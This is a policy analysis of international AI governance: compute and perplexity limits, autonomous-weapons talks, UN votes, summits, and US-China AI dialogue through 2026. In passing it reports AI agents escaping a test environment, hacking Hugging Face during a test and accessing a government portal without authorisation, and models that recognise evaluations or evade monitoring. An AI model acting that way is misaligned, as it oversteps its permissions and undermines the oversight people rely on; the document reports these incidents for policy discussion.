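| 3 | 27 × 10²⁴ | 2 months |
| 4 | 81 × 10²⁴ | 3 weeks |

During the second year, a legal run would overtake DeepSeek-R1, and soon after the fourth it would match a run of 10²⁶ operations today. Someone trying to evade the limits with 16 chips would need five years to match a run of 10²⁴ operations today if they started immediately. If they first waited two years for better algorithms, they would finish in about two years and seven months, including the wait, without breaking any limit on the number of chips.

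The parties could lower the thresholds to compensate. To keep capability constant, they would have to divide the training cap by three every year, which would bring it close to 10²² after four years. The cluster limit would shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years, and inspectors would then have to look for single machines.

Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then improve it through further training, which now includes practice at reasoning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that the same amount of computing adds different amounts of capability depending on the stage. Two models could therefore stay under the same cap on computing and differ greatly in what they can do.

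Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to restrict research as well as training. If this slowed the discovery of better algorithms, their thresholds would last longer than the table suggests. But restricting research makes the treaty depend on interviews, whistleblowers and spying for its most important task. A few researchers can develop a new algorithm without a large data centre, and no government can withdraw it once they have published it.

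### The dispute over perplexity

A limit based on results would not weaken in this way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. If a developer found a way to train a better model with the same chips, the loss would normally fall, but the amount of compute counted under a cap would stay the same.

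Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He expected powerful new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know which ones. He also expected models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make behavioural tests less reliable.

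OpenAI's leaders adopted the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They did say that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Their proposal thus offers a measure but does not yet include a means of verification.

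Models read text in pieces called tokens, and an early objection was that loss per token depends on how a model divides the text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other divides it into 1,600, its loss per token is 0.63, and it appears to have crossed a limit that the first has not reached. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct, and they are probably right, because developers could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

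The other objections are harder to answer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised three on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but pointed out that the loss after pretraining does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves through rewards and penalties. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, gives two examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

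Kaplan also thought that developers could cheat with almost no downside, by changing training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit would reward companies for making their scores look worse, whereas they usually try to make them look better. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that acts against its makers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty ones helped cause some recent incidents.

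Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found support for the first objection in OpenAI's own graph. The graph showed little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Mowshowitz still thought the figures were highly useful, and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements", so Kaplan's examples are an argument against using perplexity alone.

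Others would keep limits on computing. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a limit on finished models lets companies go on discovering better algorithms, which China might then steal. A cap on all of a company's computing, including its experiments, would slow those discoveries too. Such a cap also suits treaties better, because inspectors can count chips from outside a company but could measure perplexity only by running the model on text it had never seen. Rivals would need secure testing to do that, which Scher and Thiergart thought existing chips could not yet provide.

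Kaplan would add three measures to perplexity: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He suggested combining them with a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that companies wait before using a new model to develop a stronger one. Inspectors could not verify the wait by counting chips, because the same chips would be running the same model whether it was used to serve customers or to design its successor. They would have to read the company's internal records and question its researchers.

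## The record of multilateral diplomacy on AI

Methods for verifying a limit on AI are useful only once governments have agreed on one. Governments have discussed AI since 2014 at the United Nations, at summits and in smaller groups. These talks have produced many texts but few obligations. We can judge each effort by who takes part, what they have promised, how anyone checks that they keep those promises, and whether any state or company now behaves differently.

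### Autonomous weapons

The oldest of these talks concern autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that produced the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The convention's 128 members, including China, Russia and the United States, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

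Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm institute SIPRI, describe long arguments over definitions that were really about how many weapons the rules would cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal", which is in the group's title. Most other states feared that the word would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that perform all three steps themselves, since a looser definition might include guided missiles. The United States also maintained that human control and judgment help an army obey the law but are not themselves legal requirements.

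In September 2026, experts from the treaty's member states finished three years of work. Burkhalter reports in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that they agreed on a definition and some basic principles. Two months later, at the treaty's review conference, seven states led by Austria and Brazil proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

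*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened over the week. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group.

- Early in the week: negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- Friday afternoon: negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law.
- Friday night: agree on an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
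- About 2 a.m. on Saturday: negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 a.m.: "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions.

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate". The experts now have until 2028 to write a text, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". That description has some merit, because the previous mandate was only to work out elements of an instrument. But Russia and the United States can veto the result.

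The talks have had little visible effect on armies. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as already in use and spreading fast. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) is more cautious, reporting activists' view that drones able to choose their own targets have appeared in a few conflicts but not yet on a large scale. Technical limits probably explain the small scale better than diplomacy does, since human pilots still steered most of the drones in Ukraine.

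States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Opponents could not then block it, but the strongest military powers could stay out. China, Russia and the United States never joined the landmine ban, and by late 2025 several of its members reportedly intended to leave.

### Votes at the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions by majority vote, so no state has a veto, but the resolutions are not legally binding. The Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The table shows three votes from 1 December 2025, recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

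| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States had voted for the autonomous weapons resolution in 2024, and Israel had abstained. Bruun and colleagues attribute the change partly to the new American administration. Support elsewhere has hardly changed. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 166 states were in favour in 2024 and 163 in 2026. China abstained on autonomous weapons in 2025 and did not vote against either of the other texts.

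The first two resolutions won large majorities partly because they required little of states. One encouraged the CCW's members to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". The other set up three days of informal discussions in Geneva, after which UNODA would write a factual summary.

The resolution on nuclear command went further and demanded that humans keep control of these systems until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, although all three have said that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the reference to disarmament, or to letting the Assembly set rules for their arsenals. A state can follow a norm and still refuse to let others make it an obligation, so votes are an imperfect guide to what governments do.

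Votes on civilian AI have become more divided. In November 2026 a committee of the Assembly approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. Kommersant reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it and that the draft leaves out military uses. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) says the United States and the European Union objected. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

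### Responsible use of military AI

Governments have also made promises outside the UN about military AI. In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM.

| Summit | States endorsing the final text | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, 2023 | more than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | more than 60 | No | Yes |
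| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

The A Coruña text has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, says that 85 countries attended the summit. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" over responsible limits. That cannot fully explain why countries declined to sign, since nobody checks whether states follow the principles and signing them places little burden on an army. Several delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, doubts that there will be a fourth summit.

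The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. It says that states should obey humanitarian law when they use military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, test them, train their operators, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, most of them American allies or partners, but China and Russia have not. An early draft included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which was removed from the final version.

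The Political Declaration has no inspectors and no penalties. It mostly repeated existing American policy, so its best chance of changing behaviour was to spread that policy to armies with less experience of AI. It is hard to tell whether this happened, because signatories do not have to report what they have changed.

### From safety to impact

The best-known summits have been about civilian AI. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain persuaded 28 countries, including China and the United States, to agree that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should study the danger together. At Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks describing how they would identify and reduce severe risks.

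The agenda widened at France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, which gave more attention to jobs, energy and access to the technology. Yoshua Bengio, who had led an international scientific report on AI safety, presented its conclusions only at side events. Bruun and colleagues record that 62 states signed the final declaration. China signed, but Britain and the United States refused. The wider agenda disappointed campaigners for AI safety, while critics of their focus on future catastrophes welcomed it. India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026.

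These summits have nevertheless changed behaviour more visibly than the military talks. Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced models around the time of Bletchley, and both countries' testers examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. Major companies published the frameworks they had promised. The European Union went further with its AI Act and a code of practice under which developers assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. By January 2026 most large Western developers had signed the code, but no Chinese company had. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

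The companies' frameworks do not solve the problem between states, because each company decides for itself what counts as too dangerous, and a government in a hurry could ask it to change that decision.

### A scientific panel and a Chinese alternative

The General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and reports on the technology's opportunities and risks, but does not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every country discuss the subject and meets alongside other UN events. The United States argued the day before the Dialogue's launch that central control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments, and it did not attend the launch.

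China has taken the opposite approach. In 2025 it issued a plan for global AI governance and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, emphasising sharing technology and training people in poorer countries. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes a further Chinese statement in October 2026, the Xiong'an Vision, which called for rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation. Its intended audience is large, since a UN advisory body had found that 118 of the UN's 193 members took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives.

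A country that cannot build advanced AI may gain more from help with using it than from a promise of restraint between two distant powers. The Chinese proposal therefore offers many governments something they want, without requiring China to limit its own development. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue held in July, found the two countries moving further apart at that year's meetings, although they were also negotiating directly.

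The divide was plain at the UN in September. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, writes for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, and the page summarises the week:

- On Monday the scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control.
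- On Tuesday Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.
- On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

Aguirre welcomed the calls but wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Unlike a treaty, these measures don't need the consent of Washington or Beijing. The European Union could hurt a company by barring it, but a small country that did the same might only lose the service.

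### What the frameworks leave out

None of these efforts covers both military uses and the development of the most capable AI.

| Framework | Military uses | The most capable AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCW talks | Autonomous weapons only | No |
| Assembly resolutions of December 2025 | Yes | Not specifically |
| REAIM | Yes | Not specifically |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Not specifically |
| Safety summits | Not in the main declarations | Yes at first, less since 2025 |
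| UN scientific panel | No | Can report on it |
| Global Dialogue | No | Can discuss it |
| China's proposed organisation | No | Not specifically |

Four of the eight leave out military uses, and the other four set no rules specifically for the most capable systems. If a defence ministry secretly tried to build superintelligence, the UN's civilian bodies could not examine the project because it was military, and the CCW talks would not cover it because a research system is not a weapon that selects targets. Binding law has the same gap, since the EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence.

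This separation suits governments, which can discuss civilian AI without opening their armed forces to scrutiny. It doesn't suit a dual-use technology.

### Are soft agreements worth having?

Supporters of declarations argue that norms have often come before treaties. In 1958 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty. The Soviets resumed in 1961, yet two years later all three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. Diplomats who have spent years working out what an autonomous weapon is will also have less to settle if their governments decide to ban such weapons.

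*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* makes a more technical case for starting small, arguing that neither diplomats nor inspectors are ready for advanced AI. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors used a neutron detector to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will behave dangerously, and methods for reading its internal workings are still too immature to convince all experts. The paper suggests that it may be too early for formal AI arms control. While AI researchers develop better ways to verify an agreement, states could use confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what any state can have.

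The paper is right about behaviour, but a treaty could limit computing instead, and there political will is the more immediate obstacle.

Critics object that soft agreements do not slow the AI race. None of the eight frameworks limits chips, training runs or research, so a state could keep every promise in them and still develop AI as fast as possible. The frameworks also move slowly. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will use sixteen times as much computing power at the end of the CCW's two extra years as at the start. And the countries whose restraint matters most have been leaving, as the United States did at REAIM.

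The objection is convincing for agreements meant to stop one state from dominating the others, but weaker for agreements that states will warn each other of accidents.

Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 will test how much a non-binding agreement can achieve. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Disclosure and independent checks would go furthest beyond existing declarations, because outsiders could see whether companies complied. The G20 works by consensus among large economies that include China, Russia and the United States, so these are also the parts most likely to be dropped, particularly after Trump's speech in September. Britain could impose both on companies at home without other countries' consent, but Business Quarter reported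 in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI law.

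## The record of talks between the United States and China

China and the United States could agree on limits on AI without waiting for the G20 or the UN. Their officials have discussed AI directly since 2024 and have so far agreed on one statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. American officials say one meeting also produced an understanding about military AI, but official Chinese accounts of that meeting do not mention it. None of this limits how capable either country's AI can become.

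### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to begin government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the officials discussed the technology's risks and how the world should govern it. The White House said the American side had raised Chinese misuse of AI, and China's foreign ministry said its side had objected to American restrictions. The meeting ended without a joint statement.

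Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, called it an important first step. The promise required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision. It also allows both governments to use AI to advise the people who decide.

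At the same meeting, Xi criticized American export controls. American officials had described their policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. Xi said a major country should not behave this way.

The Geneva talks never had a second round. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the two governments next held official talks on AI in September 2026, twenty-eight months after Geneva.

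### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days later the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Trump told reporters that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, telling CNBC that the two countries would draw up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. This is an easier subject than either country's army, because both governments want to stop such groups and neither has to give up anything of its own.

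Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, attributes some of China's interest in talks to Mythos, the Anthropic model that had found thousands of software flaws. Chinese officials first treated it as hype or an excuse to restrict China's access to American AI. Later they worried that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. This is some evidence for Niall Ferguson's view that China's vulnerability gives it a reason to want limits, though so far that vulnerability has only led China to join talks.

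The two presidents also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington presented the summit as a set of deals and Beijing as a doctrine. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) adds that the phrase is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance. It is therefore much broader than the 1990 nuclear definition.

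### Washington, September 2026

After the Beijing summit, the teams already negotiating over trade took over the AI talks. On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in a single sentence at the end. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* says the officials discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats.

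Fudan University points out that trade officials meet often, which makes theirs one of the steadier channels between the two governments. But they do not command armed forces or run AI laboratories, so they would have to pass any warning on to the people who do. AI talks held alongside trade talks could also collapse with them. China set a precedent in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

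By the end of Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, but it found no major breakthroughs.

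Neither government explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If an agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, a quick explanation from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But if the agent broke into a network and did no damage, or the company caught it just in time, one government might consider this a serious incident while the other might prefer to keep it quiet.

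### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said on CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). The administration uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean all AI.

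Beijing did not confirm this in its published account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should guard against its safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control. The sentence does not mention armed forces, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's opinion, not as an agreement between the two sides. Xinhua's longer report in Chinese uses the same general wording.

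Bessent may still have described a real agreement. China had already accepted human control over nuclear weapons, and Xi's general formula could easily cover other military decisions. But a government can more easily deny or reinterpret a promise it has never published. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that appears in neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks.

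Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. In the first, it covers "any" military decision that AI makes, while in the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A ship's defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second. The second would also allow AI to choose hundreds of targets within an operation that a person had approved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

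### The American and Chinese texts

The governments also described the September agreement differently, although they published their texts within about a day of each other.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue (September) | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
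| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Humans take part in military decisions, and AI may not carry out major military actions autonomously | AI always remains under human control |

The White House said in September that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's text uses "AI" throughout. In November, Xinhua's Chinese-language report used the word for superintelligence once, listing it after farm products and energy among the subjects on which Trump wanted more cooperation. This difference in wording would matter if the two governments negotiated limits, because they would have to agree on which systems the limits covered.

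### Have the dialogue and the channel started?

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent had said the two countries had launched the dialogue. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Xinhua's account of that meeting mentions no separate session on AI.

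The alert channel between the two governments was probably not working by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on 12 November that they were still developing it and also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models, but the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They could easily show that it works by sending a test message, as was done on the Cold War hotline.

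### What Washington wants

The Trump administration wants to stay ahead of China in AI and to hold talks from that position. Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". In November he called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also wants to build American practices and values into AI models and spread them around the world, so the dialogue is partly a contest over whose rules other countries will follow.

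Washington has been less consistent about selling chips. During the May summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Together they could buy about 750,000, not far short of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Trump first said that chips had not come up in Beijing, then said that they had. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

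These decisions change the balance of power much more than anything the two governments have agreed about AI. The decisions remain outside the dialogue, and Washington can reverse them whenever it likes.

### What Beijing wants

China wants computing power without depending on the United States for it. Its government held up the H200 purchases even though Chinese AI companies want the chips. Fudan's researchers give two reasons. First, the American rules require a share of the revenue to go to the US government, which Beijing sees as a tax on its development. Second, the chips must pass through the United States for testing, where someone could tamper with them or install a back door. The same suspicion would make it hard to use security devices built into American chips to verify an agreement.

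Lee describes a disagreement inside China, where security officials want American chips to be a stopgap at most and others care more about rapid development. Bessent thinks Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because China is trying to build its own chips, an effort he considers many years behind. These explanations can all be true. In July, Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) argued that further American controls would only push China towards self-sufficiency. They also claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race.

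Chinese officials have begun to write about a danger that AI poses no matter which country leads. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

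The Qiushi essay is modestly encouraging, because in the RAND model of racing, restraint can be stable only if each government thinks the shared danger is large. Qiushi tells party members how to think about a subject, so it is better evidence of official opinion than a speech for foreigners. But the essay does not commit China to slowing down. Lee expects Beijing to pursue guardrails and faster deployment together because it sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead.

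### The argument over restraint in Washington

The strongest American pressure for restraint has come from the AI industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments would need such tools before they could agree to slow down.

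In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei argued that a slowdown would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should stop China from becoming the dominant AI power. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei feared Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

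Both governments reacted with suspicion. Trump called the fear of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Each side took even a proposal for restraint as a move by its rival, which is an example of the security dilemma. The language softened before the Washington summit, where Xi told Trump that AI should always remain under human control.

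In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei set out possible legislation for the leading American developers:

- They would have to assess the risks of their models and submit them to outside testing.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- The government could block risky training.
- A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

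Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because of China. If Chinese models are about nine months behind and each 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days, three waits would erase the American lead. The actual delays would probably be shorter, because developers could continue their research with people and older models. But an American government that values its lead above all would want China to accept a similar rule, and inspectors would find compliance especially hard to verify.

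David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. The worry is reasonable because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new company can. But Sacks's objection does not address the argument about danger, and rules that suit Anthropic could still make the public safer.

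Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few races. But it found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, which makes strong legislation much more likely. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

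Congress cannot conduct the talks with China, although limits on American companies would give American negotiators something to offer in return for limits in China. Congress may also make the talks harder. Before the May summit, a House committee advanced a bill to coordinate American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Many politicians who want stricter safety rules at home also want to sell less to China.

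### Judging the agreements by the three tests

The agreements do not address the first problem, a rapid shift in power. Like the multilateral frameworks, they set no limits on what either country can build. The promises of human control restrict only how a state uses AI, and could slow that state a little in battle.

The talks suggest that both countries want to avoid accidents and that neither has offered to slow down. Trump said in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." After Shenzhen, Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition. Sarah Kreps, commenting on the Washington summit for ABC News, thought it was very difficult for the two countries to "take aggressive action together" because both value AI for competition. Still, they reached some agreement while tightening chip controls and arguing about Taiwan, which shows that countries can cooperate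 on accidents even when relations are tense.

The agreements also contain no means of checking compliance. An outsider cannot see whether an officer considered a strike carefully or approved it because the software recommended it. The incident channel needs less inspection, because a government that receives a warning can often compare it with what its own experts find. But a government cannot easily tell when its rival has hidden an incident, and a rival that attacked deliberately could use the channel to claim the attack was an accident.

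The channel is still the most useful result of the talks, provided that the two governments get it working, because it could help even if they continue to race. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. By reporting minor incidents first, each side could learn while little is at stake whether the other's warnings are true. When Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December, they could settle what counts as an incident.
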